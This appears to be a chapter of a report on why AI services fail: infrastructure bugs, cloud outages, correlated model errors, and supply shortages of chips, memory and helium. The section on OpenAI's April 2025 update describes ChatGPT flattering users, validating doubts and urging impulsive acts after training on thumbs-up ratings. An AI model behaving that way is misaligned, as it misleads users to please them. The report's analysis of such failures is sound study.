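In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic eventually found three faults, all in the systems that run the models.

One was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent some requests for a model called Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic increased the share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour two days later. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong.

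On 25 August engineers introduced a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. Claude then occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of answers to English questions, or made obvious mistakes in code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The remaining fault was in a compiler, a program that translates engineers' code into instructions for a chip. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token and choosing among the more likely ones. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find the more likely tokens, and the compiler bug sometimes made it return completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until late August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had solved the underlying problem. After that, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next,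 and the errors could change when engineers turned on debugging tools.

Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the routing error began. The company corrected that error on 4 September, but the fix did not reach every platform until 18 September. Its usual tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The mixture of symptoms also made the complaints look random. Privacy controls that protect confidentiality made the loss of integrity harder to find, because they restrict engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback.

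Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on its live systems, but complaints returned the following spring. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes them to three unrelated product changes in March and April. In one, engineers wanted to clear Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive (Anthropic, quoted in Willison, 2026). According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, developers who connected to the models directly were not affected, so checks on the model alone would probably have found nothing wrong.

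### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 failure in the model itself. An update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

In one stage of training, OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them in several ways, and trains the model to produce more of the kinds that score higher. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. It also included changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

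OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday its staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday they started to restore the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, which is an upper limit on how many people used the flattering version. The Groningen hospital probably did not use it, because the update was for ChatGPT and the hospital reaches GPT-4o through Azure.

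Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests had looked good and a small group of trial users had liked the new version. But asking people whether they like an answer is a poor way to detect flattery, so the trial had the same weakness as the thumbs-up score. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the test and trial results, which it later admitted was a mistake.

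This loss does not fit the usual aims of computer security well. No private data leaked, ChatGPT remained available, and it is hard to call the change a loss of integrity when OpenAI had approved it.

### What Ookla counted

Ookla, a company that measures internet performance, studied disruptions at four AI services and two cloud companies. It used 3.72 million reports that US users made to Downdetector, a website for reporting service problems, from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) summarises the results.

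Ookla counts a day as highly disrupted for a service when that service receives more than ten times its own median daily number of reports over the 471 days. Two services highly disrupted on the same date count as two service-days. The four AI services had 6 highly disrupted service-days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Google's Gemini for 7, Microsoft's Copilot for 3 and ChatGPT for 2.

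Claude was not necessarily almost 20 times less reliable than ChatGPT, because the threshold for a highly disrupted day depends on each service's median number of reports. Claude received hardly any reports in early 2025 and had no steady flow of them until mid-July, which lowered its median for the whole period and therefore its threshold. If, hypothetically, Claude's median were 100 reports a day and ChatGPT's were 2,000, a day with 1,500 reports would count as highly disrupted for Claude, but a day with 15,000 would not count for ChatGPT. In the real data, ChatGPT had four of the five days with the most reports for any AI app, including about 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025.

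A service with more users also gets more complaints about the same fault. User reports of problems with Claude nearly tripled between February and March 2026. I expect worse service explains part of that increase, but the number of reports alone can't show how much came from growth in users.

The gap appears smaller in the providers' own calculations, which cover a later period than Ookla's. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives 90-day availability in September 2026 as 99.64 percent for ChatGPT and 99.4 percent for Claude's website, or about 8 and 13 hours of downtime.

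User reports are good evidence that many people had trouble at the same time, but much weaker evidence of the cause, because a failed prompt looks the same to the user whether the fault lies with the AI provider, its cloud supplier or the login system. They also reveal little about silent errors, such as a chatbot agreeing too readily with its users, because few people would report those to Downdetector.

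### Which failures could an attacker imitate?

An attacker could produce most of these symptoms. Overload is the easiest, since anyone with enough computers can flood a service with requests. Chen and colleagues describe a malicious user who caused a capacity shortage by getting round a limit on job size. Engineers blocked the user and enforced the limit. In other cases, a single customer's requests overloaded a service, and engineers slowed that customer down.

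An intruder with an engineer's password could make the same bad settings change as a tired engineer. If the provider trains on thumbs-up ratings, people who wanted a more flattering model could coordinate theirs. Imitating a worn-out chip is harder because it usually requires deep access to the machine. But an intruder with that access who altered a few parameters might go unnoticed among the hardware faults that occur every day in large clusters.

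Engineers diagnosing a failure often start with only a symptom. In Chen and colleagues' data, people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3 percent of AI incidents, compared with 13.7 percent of incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services. A customer can report that the output is gibberish but can't see whether the cause is a faulty chip, a wrong setting, a bug or misuse. AI incidents also took about 70 percent longer to bring under control than incidents in the other services.

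A fault that starts just after an update probably came from the update. But Anthropic did not immediately connect the surge of complaints on 29 August 2025 with the traffic change it had made that day.

Defences against attackers can also make an accident worse. On 23 July 2026, a supplier's network maintenance went wrong and disrupted OpenAI's traffic in one region. Services had begun to recover by 11:16 a.m. California time, but the supplier's automatic protection against floods of hostile traffic then caused a second wave of disruption. OpenAI (2026) reports that full recovery took until 2:26 p.m.

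## Why do rival AI services fail together?

A customer can prepare for outages by paying for a second AI provider, but switching to it helps only if it is still running when the first one fails. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several components that people had assumed were independent.

### How much a second provider is worth

Suppose two providers are each down 0.5 percent of the time, which is close to the figures for ChatGPT and Claude in September 2026. If their failures are unrelated, both would be down at once 0.0025 percent of the time (0.5 percent × 0.5 percent). A customer who can use either provider would then be without both for about 13 minutes a year.

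The beta-factor model, which engineers developed for nuclear plants in the 1970s, drops the assumption that all failures are unrelated. A fraction of each component's failures, called β, comes from causes that disable every component at once. The rest strike each component separately. If q is the share of time that each provider is down, then

share of time both are down ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With β at one tenth, the first term is 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 and the second is 0.0045², or about 0.00002. The total is 0.052 percent of the time, or four and a half hours a year. That is about 20 times the earlier figure, and almost all of it comes from the first term.

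A third provider would hardly help. If failures were independent, it would cut the time without any service to about four seconds a year. But with β at one tenth, the customer would still have no service for nearly four hours and 23 minutes a year, because the shared cause disables all three providers. With only two providers, lowering β to one hundredth would cut that time to about 39 minutes. A customer may therefore gain more by finding out what the first two providers have in common than by signing a third contract.

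The figure of one tenth is only an illustration. The model is also crude, since a real shared fault often disables only part of a service. A β estimated from past accidents will be too low for deliberate attacks, because attackers will look for whatever the services share.

### Google's blank policy and Cloudflare's missing store

Google Cloud rents computing power to other companies and checks each request against the customer's permissions and quotas. In 2025, Google added code to the software that does this checking. It released the code one region at a time, which normally lets engineers catch a fault before it spreads. But the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived, and none arrived during the release.

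A policy with some blank fields arrived on 12 June, at about 10:45 a.m. California time. According to Google's incident report, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company's databases copied the policy around the world within seconds. The checking software in every region tried to read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again. Google released its code gradually but had no such precaution for the data the code read. Its engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, according to a longer extract from the report that Ventrata, a Google customer, published on its status page.

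Seven minutes after the blank policy arrived, Cloudflare staff noticed that new devices could not register with one of the company's services. Cloudflare runs a network that stands between websites and their visitors, and it also runs AI models for customers. In *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*, Hartman and Desai (2025) trace the failure to Workers KV, which stores settings and login data that many Cloudflare products read. Cloudflare had designed Workers KV to run separately in each location with no single point of failure, but it relied on one central store for the authoritative copy of the data. Engineers had removed one storage provider while they rebuilt that store, and part of the remaining storage ran on another company's cloud. Hartman and Desai don't name the company, but ThousandEyes, which monitors networks, identifies it as Google.

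About 90 percent of requests to Workers KV failed during the outage, which lasted 2 hours and 28 minutes. Cloudflare's own AI service could not answer any requests, because it gets its routing instructions from Workers KV. Up to 97 percent of requests also failed on AI Gateway, a product that customers place between their software and the models of several AI providers. A customer who relied on AI Gateway to switch between providers would have lost that ability.

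Some of the damage came from security features working as designed. Cloudflare's login service refuses anyone whose identity it can't check, so it rejected every login that depended on a person's identity. Elsewhere, engineers put access first and turned off part of a test that separates people from bots, so that visitors could still reach websites. While it was off, an attacker might have been able to reuse a valid pass. Hartman and Desai nonetheless write that the outage was not "the result of an attack or other security event", an everyday example of the intent-based definition.

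### How spare copies caused an outage at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS), another large cloud company, had a failure that began in systems it had built for reliability. Many other AWS services depend on a database called DynamoDB. Programs reach DynamoDB by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names into the numerical addresses of machines.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how the addresses vanished. One program regularly writes a new plan listing the machines that DynamoDB's name should point to. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans. Each runs independently in a separate group of data centres, so the others can carry on if one fails.

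Late on 19 October 2025, one Enactor in the Northern Virginia region was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, a second Enactor had installed a much newer plan. The slow Enactor overwrote that plan with its own. The second Enactor then began its usual clean-up and deleted the slow Enactor's plan because it was many generations old. This left DynamoDB's name pointing to nothing, and the automatic system could not repair the record. This particular race could not have happened with only one Enactor.

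Engineers restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted more than 14 hours. AWS's software for starting new servers has to check in with each physical machine every few minutes to keep it registered, and these checks depend on DynamoDB. During the outage, many registrations lapsed. When the database came back, the software tried to renew so many that renewals expired before they finished and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering from it. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines.

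New servers could then start, but their network settings arrived late. Automatic checks marked some of them as broken, and the system removed working capacity along with them. Engineers had to switch off the automatic removal.

Servers that were already running kept running, although services they depended on may have failed. An AI company with enough servers running could have kept answering requests, but one that needed more for the morning's traffic could not have added them. Moving to another region was also hard for some customers, who could not log in to AWS's management website there while the database was unreachable.

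### An oversized file at Cloudflare

On 18 November 2025 Cloudflare failed again, this time because of a fault in its own systems rather than Google's. The company had changed the permissions on one of its databases, which then began to produce duplicate entries in a file that helps Cloudflare recognise bots. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the file doubled in size. The company's systems copied it to every machine in the network, where it exceeded the software's limit on file length and caused the software to crash. ThousandEyes (2025) measured visitors' requests reaching Cloudflare's machines and failing there, which is consistent with this account.

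During a Cloudflare outage, many people could reach neither ChatGPT nor Claude, although the models themselves had not failed. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models separately and rent different data centres, but their customers reached both services through Cloudflare.

The untested file that Cloudflare copied so widely lists the traits that its machine-learning model uses to score each request. The file has to keep up with bots that change their behaviour, so the company can't release it region by region over several weeks, as it might with new code. Software that ignored the bad file and kept using the previous one would have been a better safeguard. Google's checking software lacked the same kind of protection in June.

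### Can users who leave one service overload the next?

Rivals could also fail together if one service fails and its users move to another and overload it. Suppose a large provider answers 10,000 requests a second, while a small one answers 1,000 and can handle at most 1,250. If the large one fails and 3 percent of its requests move to the small one, the small one receives 1,300 and has to turn some away. If the small one fails, the large one receives at most 1,000 more, which it can easily handle if it has the same proportion of spare capacity.

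Within a single company, the loss of one system can overload those that remain. On 19 July 2026, maintenance on OpenAI's cloud infrastructure caused the loss of one regional copy of a database that supports its identity service. OpenAI reports that the remaining copies in the region could not handle the full workload. Requests slowed or failed, which made the service's cache (a store of recent answers that reduces database queries) less effective and further increased the load on the database. Engineers ended the problem by sending traffic to other regions.

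There is little evidence that an outage at one company overloads its rivals. International Business Times' *OpenAI ChatGPT Down* mentions increased activity at Claude, Gemini and Copilot during one ChatGPT outage, which suggests that users switch services, but it doesn't show that any of the three ran out of capacity. The risk of overload may grow as more customers set their software to switch providers automatically, because programs can all switch within seconds, while people take several minutes.

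### What happened on 3 September 2026?

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had trouble on the same Thursday morning. In California time, the companies' notices and statements give this sequence:

| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 6:30 a.m. | About 10:05 a.m. | An outage at a compute centre in Memphis |
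| ChatGPT | 7:43 a.m. | Routing fix at 8:17 a.m., with more errors later | A routing error |

Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculates that all three were affected at once for 93 minutes, from the start of ChatGPT's trouble to Claude's recovery. The overlap was 34 minutes if we count only the routing error. The larger figure may be closer to what customers experienced, because Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) notes that OpenAI's status page recorded a further period of errors.

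Google's Gemini may also have failed, as a fourth service, but this is less certain. Google posted no matching incident on its public service page, although *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026) mentions outside monitoring that found a shorter rise in failures.

Microsoft was suspected early on because its email and other Microsoft 365 services failed the same day as the three AI services, but that doesn't mean the same fault affected the chatbots. The Express Tribune's *Major AI platforms suffer outages* (2026) described the AI services as recovering together with Microsoft's email after "a technical issue". CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no broad incident on Azure's public dashboard, and Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were operating normally. A dependency that no status page shows could still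 have contributed, but nobody has produced evidence of one.

The case for a link between Claude and Grok is much stronger. Ji reports in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* that in May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to rent all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 GPUs. SpaceX, which owns the company that makes Grok, did not name the "compute partners" to whom it apologised. Claude's trouble began within about seven minutes of Grok's, and only some of Claude's models failed, as one might expect if Anthropic had lost one of several sites. Anthropic identified the cause within 15 minutes of its first message, according to the copy of its notices in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), but did not name it in the notices.

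A single fault is harder to explain if Anthropic really had all of Colossus 1, because Grok should then have been running on other machines. The fault would have had to reach both sets, perhaps through shared power, cooling or network equipment. SpaceX has not disclosed what went wrong, and according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026), Anthropic had not said whether its trouble was related.

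ChatGPT probably failed separately. OpenAI blamed a routing error that began more than an hour after the Claude and Grok outages, and it did not cite an outside source when WIRED asked. Some people on X suggested that Claude and Grok users had switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. A surge in traffic could in principle expose a routing fault, but OpenAI mentioned no surge, and ChatGPT's size makes it the least likely of the three to be overloaded by its rivals' users.

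ChatGPT's failure could plausibly have been a coincidence. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, rightly called it unusual for all three services to go down at once, but overlaps between two services are less rare than they seem. ChatGPT and Claude had about 8 and 13 hours of downtime in a 90-day period. If, for simplicity, we treat each hour as a separate outage, there are 104 possible pairs, each with about a 2 in 2,160 chance of overlapping. That gives roughly a one in ten chance of at least one overlap in 90 days by luck. The chance is higher if outages tend to happen during busy working hours.

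The same rough method gives about a 1 in 700 chance that any of Claude's 13 outages would begin within seven minutes of a particular Grok outage. This is not proof, because people who look for coincidences after the event will always find some. But it is consistent with Claude and Grok having a common cause that ChatGPT did not share.

The programming tool Cursor uses models from several providers, but it still had trouble, which it attributed to the failures of Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times. The cause of those failures mattered less to customers that morning than it does for their next contract. If Claude and Grok share a building, they are poor backups for each other, but a coincidence is no reason to avoid pairing Claude with ChatGPT. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told ITPro that customers can't assess this kind of risk when providers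 leave the cause unclear, which in terms of the model means they can't estimate β.

### When the shared part belongs to the customer

On 12 and 13 November 2026, a Microsoft 365 outage broke the connectors that rival AI assistants use to read a customer's email, calendar or files. Switching assistants would not have helped, because the new one would have needed access to the same mailbox.

A list of AI providers and their clouds would not show this dependency, because the customer chose the shared supplier for another purpose. Similarly, the hospital in Groningen could persuade Epic to offer a second model for drafting discharge letters, from a different company and in a different cloud, but both models would still need Epic's software to send them the patient's notes.

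### Models that make the same mistake

Two services can also fail together by giving the same wrong answer while both are running. The theory comes from hiring and lending, where many organisations may use one program to judge applicants. *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) borrowed the term "monoculture" from farming, where a disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if everyone plants one crop. The paper showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without a shock like a crop disease.

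In Kleinberg and Raghavan's basic model, two firms hire one after the other from the same applicants. If each firm relies on its own judgement, the second assesses the remaining applicants independently and may notice someone the first underrated. If both use the same algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice, and any mistake in the ranking affects both. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that even when the algorithm is more accurate than either firm's own judgement, and each firm is better off using it whatever the other does, the two can end up with worse hires overall than if neither had used it.

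Shared failures can be worse for job applicants. If five employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 10 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all five will reject that person once in 100,000 cases. If they all use one program with the same error rate, all five will reject that person once in ten cases.

Buying from different AI companies should restore some variety, but perhaps less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same design, tended to share more errors. The larger and more accurate models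 also had highly correlated errors, even when their companies and designs differed.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) used a different measure and also found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions even if their errors are unrelated, so the measure subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. The paper also found that a model acting as a judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it.

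Some of this similarity may come from the tests. As models improve, a growing share of their remaining errors are on questions that are ambiguous or have a wrong official answer, and good models would tend to agree on those. The models in both papers are also old by the standards of late 2026, so it is uncertain how strong the correlation is now. But there is little reason to assume it has disappeared, since companies still train their models on much of the same public text.

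The size of the correlation matters to anyone who uses one model to check another. Suppose the model that drafts Groningen's letters omits a change of medication from 20 of 1,000 letters, and a second model checks every draft against the notes. If the second model misses a tenth of the omissions, 2 faulty letters reach the doctor. If it tends to overlook the same details as the first model and misses half the omissions, 10 do.

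## How can shortages of chips, power or materials disrupt AI?

Rival AI services also depend on the same factories, because only a few firms can make the chips they need. A shortage of those chips therefore affects competing providers even if each trains its own model and rents its own data centre. Such a shortage can last for years, whereas engineers can undo a bad update in hours.

### From silicon to a running data centre

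A chip starts as pure silicon, which factories melt, grow into a crystal and slice into thin discs called wafers. Machines then print circuits on the wafers, one layer at a time. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints with light of a very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and both processor and memory companies want them. SK hynix, a South Korean memory maker, ordered $7.9 billion worth in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*.

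TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced processors to other companies' designs, including those of Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips. The research firm TrendForce estimated that TSMC earned about 70 percent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2025. National figures obscure this concentration. Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock* cites industry estimates that Taiwan and South Korea each have 18 percent of global chipmaking capacity, but those estimates count the simple chips in washing machines along with the processors in AI servers.

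The processor must then be joined to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast memory made of several chips stacked on top of one another. Only three firms make HBM. The joining step, called advanced packaging, fixes the processor and the HBM side by side on a shared base, and TSMC also does most of this work itself.

Finished chips need a building with enough power and cooling. According to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, air can't carry the heat away once a rack (a cabinet of servers) draws more than about 20 to 30 kilowatts, so operators have to install liquid cooling. Power reaches the site through large transformers and high-voltage lines. *The Invisible Backbone*, a report by the US policy group ARI, says new lines in the United States can take a decade to permit and build.

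### Why a surplus at one stage doesn't help another

Suppose a company has ordered 100,000 processors and has secured high-bandwidth memory for 80,000 of them, packaging for 90,000 and electricity for 60,000. It can run only 60,000. Doubling the memory would not increase that number. With enough electricity for all of them, the company could still run only 80,000, because it would lack memory for the rest.

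Moving work to a site with spare power helps only with some kinds of computing. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* rates routine data analysis as easy to move and training as very hard, because training needs thousands of processors working in step. Developers can also try to use less of whatever is scarce, for example by shrinking a model so it needs less memory.

Switching to a new supplier is also slow. An advanced chip takes about three months and hundreds of steps to make. ARI warns that minor impurities in materials could make yield, the share of chips that work, plummet. ARI is describing sabotage, but a careless new supplier could do the same damage. A factory therefore tries a new material on a few wafers and waits for the finished chips before relying on it. If it skipped the trial and found a fault in the third month, every wafer started since the change would be suspect.

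Chips that are already installed keep working during a shortage, so it rarely looks like an outage. Suppose demand for a chatbot doubles in a year, but the provider can obtain only enough new chips to raise its capacity by half. The service can then meet only three quarters of the demand. The provider has to raise prices, limit how much each customer can use, send some requests to a smaller model or postpone a new model that needs more computing. The London hospitals' cap of 80,000 tokens a minute is an example of a usage limit, although it was not reported to result from a shortage.

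### The memory shortage of 2026

The main shortage of 2026 has been in memory chips. Two common kinds are DRAM, which holds whatever a device is working on, and NAND flash, which keeps files when the power is off. IDC (2025), a market research company, traced the shortage to large memory makers shifting factories towards HBM and other memory for AI servers, which earns them more, instead of expanding production for phones and PCs.

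The shift also reduces the total amount of memory produced. Micron has told investors that HBM takes about three times the wafer area of ordinary DRAM to hold the same amount of data. If a factory that makes 100 units of ordinary memory gives 30 percent of its wafers to HBM, it will make 70 units of ordinary memory and 10 of HBM, a fifth less in total from the same number of wafers. New factories take years to build. IDC expected the supply of DRAM to grow by 16 percent and NAND by 17 percent in 2026, both below the past average, according to @IT's Japanese-language report *「安価なメモリ」の時代は終焉へ*.

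By December 2026, supply agreements and locked-in AI orders accounted for about half of available DRAM and NAND capacity, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*. This figure may include long-term agreements with other buyers, so AI's own share could be lower than the half that people often quote.

Memory normally makes up 15 to 20 percent of the cost of parts in a mid-range phone, and in August IDC put the rise in memory costs at more than 300 percent in a year. If a phone has $200 of parts, including $30 of memory, a rise of 300 percent takes the memory to $120 and the parts to $290. The manufacturer can raise the price, fit less memory or stop making the phone. Mediasat's *IDC* (2026) gives the company's December forecast, from which the 2025 figures for prices and PCs can be worked back:

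| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Average phone price | about $455 | $586 | $682 |
| PCs shipped | about 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

The average phone price is rising partly because cheap phones are disappearing. IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. That drop would raise the average even if no company raised its prices.

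These forecasts have changed a lot. In December 2025, IDC's worst case for the 2026 phone market was a fall of about 5 percent. In August 2026 it expected shipments to fall by 16.7 percent, as Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026) report in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*, and by December it had revised this to 14 percent. For 2027, the research company Counterpoint expects a fall of 6 percent, about half of IDC's 12.6 percent, according to Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026). IDC expects no relief before the second half of 2028, and even then it expects the new capacity to go to AI and other servers first.

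### Who is insecure?

The memory shortage mostly hurts people other than AI users, which matters for Baldwin's first question, "security for whom?" Large AI companies have long contracts and can outbid phone makers. Memory makers' revenue is set to grow four- to fivefold in 2026. People who buy cheap phones lose the most. Popal and colleagues count 173 million phones under $100 shipped in 2025, and report that sales in this segment fell by almost 60 percent in the second quarter of 2026. For 2027, IDC expects phone shipments to fall by 20.1 percent in the Middle East and Africa but by only 3 percent in the United States, where more buyers choose premium phones and pay in instalments.

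Baldwin's definition of security covers only what people already have. By that definition, someone who was saving for a first smartphone has lost an opportunity rather than security, but someone whose old phone breaks and who can't afford another has lost security, possibly along with access to a bank account and a doctor. No AI system has failed in either case, so a definition of AI security that covers only keeping AI running would leave out the largest measured harm of the shortage.

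AI users do pay some of the cost, but their share is harder to measure. The hospital in Groningen still gets its drafts, because Microsoft already has the machines. But if the hospital wanted to run an open-weight model as a backup in case that service failed, it would have to buy a server with a lot of memory at 2026 prices, which the shortage has raised.

Electricity causes similar conflicts. Data centres used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026). That is too little to suggest a global shortage, but data centres cluster in a few places, where the local grid may not be able to deliver the power they need. In West London, where data centres were built along a motorway, grid capacity went to whoever applied first. From 2022, some housing developers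 heard they might have to wait until 2037 for a connection. Marciniak notes that population growth and the switch to electric heating and transport also added to demand.

In Ireland, data centres' share of electricity demand rose from 5 percent in 2015 to 22 percent in 2024. The Irish regulator now requires each new data centre to provide enough generation or storage to match its maximum power demand. This protects other customers when the grid is under strain, but makes AI capacity slower and more expensive to build.

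### Three shocks that did little damage

Spruce Pine, North Carolina, supplies most of the world's very pure quartz for crucibles, the bowls in which factories melt silicon. Estimates of its share commonly range from 70 to 90 percent. Hurricane Helene flooded the area in late September 2024, and both mining companies there stopped work on the 26th. News outlets warned of a worldwide chip shortage.

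Sibelco, one of the two companies, found only minor damage to its plant and announced on 10 October that it had restarted production and shipping. It had lost about two weeks of production, or 4 percent of a year's output at a constant rate, although it needed more time to return to full capacity. A buyer with more than two weeks' stock could have carried on as normal. The town's high share of supply created the risk, but the harm depended on how long the interruption lasted. It was short because the storm had mainly hit the roads and power lines.

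A magnitude 6.4 earthquake struck southern Taiwan on 21 January 2025. TSMC evacuated some factories and had to scrap some half-finished wafers. In February it told investors that it expected to lose about NT$5.3 billion ($160 million) after insurance, roughly 0.6 percent of its revenue for that quarter. It kept its revenue forecast but expected to land near the bottom of the range. Chip factories in Taiwan are built to withstand earthquakes. The shaking ruined wafers in production, which TSMC could replace in a few months, but not the machines, some of which would have taken much longer to replace.

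Northern Virginia has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres. On 10 July 2024, a faulty surge arrester on a transmission line there caused a series of brief voltage dips. Data centres switched to their own backup supplies to protect themselves, and about 1,500 megawatts of demand left the grid almost at once, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid. This left the grid with too much power. Operators kept the voltage down by reducing generation, but ARI warns that a larger disconnection could destabilise a whole region's grid. Switching to backup power is a sensible precaution for each data centre, but it can endanger the grid when many do it at the same moment. Most AI data centres also have only short-term backup power, so they could not keep running through a long blackout.

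### Helium from Qatar

Chipmakers use helium to cool wafers and EUV machines, carry reactive chemicals, and find leaks in vacuum chambers, and they have no good substitute for it. Qatar produced a third of the world's helium in 2025, about 63 million of 190 million cubic metres. It stopped production at Ras Laffan, its main gas complex, on 2 March 2026 after Iranian drone strikes. The war also closed the Strait of Hormuz to most Western shipping and stranded about 200 special helium containers, according to *A Helium Shortage Is About to Hit the Chip Industry* (Small, 2026).

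Chipmakers in South Korea and Taiwan looked badly exposed because both countries relied heavily on Qatar for gas. South Korea bought 64.7 percent of its helium there in 2025. Taiwan bought nearly 88 percent of its rare gases there, up from 46 percent four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). Helium prices rose by 40 to 100 percent. One consultant warned that if the stoppage lasted more than about two weeks, gas distributors might spend months moving refrigerated equipment and checking new suppliers.

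The disruption lasted far longer than two weeks, but the chipmakers coped better than those figures suggested. SK hynix said it had enough stock and several suppliers, and TSMC expected no significant short-term effect, according to Jacobs, in *Drone strikes halt a third of the world's helium supply*. South Korea had received a warning in 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine cut supplies of helium and neon. By July 2026 the United States had become the main source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, as Wang (2026) shows in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*.

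Helium is also a small part of the cost of a chip, so a chipmaker can pay double for it and outbid a hospital that needs it for an MRI scanner. This probably shifted some of the shortage to other users. The number of chips lost worldwide is unclear but probably small. Mediasat's summary of IDC's December forecast attributes the memory shortage to AI demand and doesn't mention helium, which it might have mentioned if a lack of the gas had slowed production.

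The helium shortage is not over. QatarEnergy, the state company that runs Ras Laffan, has announced a lasting 14 percent cut in helium exports because of damage to the plant, and some analysts think the plant will take about five years to recover. If Qatar exports nearly all the helium it produces, the cut is only about 5 percent of world supply, so most of the original loss came from the stoppage and the blocked shipping route. On 10 July China temporarily banned its own helium exports, which Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*, interprets as a sign that Beijing expected the shortage to continue. Asian chipmakers now rely heavily on American helium, and another article by Wang, *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*, describes this reliance as a new danger.

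### The Gulf data centres

The same war did much more lasting damage to data centres. In early March 2026, drones struck two of AWS's three availability zones (separate groups of data centres) in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a site in Bahrain. Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* describes structural damage, lost power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting.

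These were deliberate attacks, so both definitions of security cover them, but they also show what happens when the building itself is lost. The whole Bahrain region became unavailable after a second zone was disrupted in April. In September, AWS announced that it could not restore Bahrain or one of the zones in the Emirates, and some customers' data was permanently lost (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). AWS said the damage had exceeded what its multi-zone services were "designed to withstand". In the beta-factor model, the zones were independent for fires and power cuts, but β was much higher for a war.

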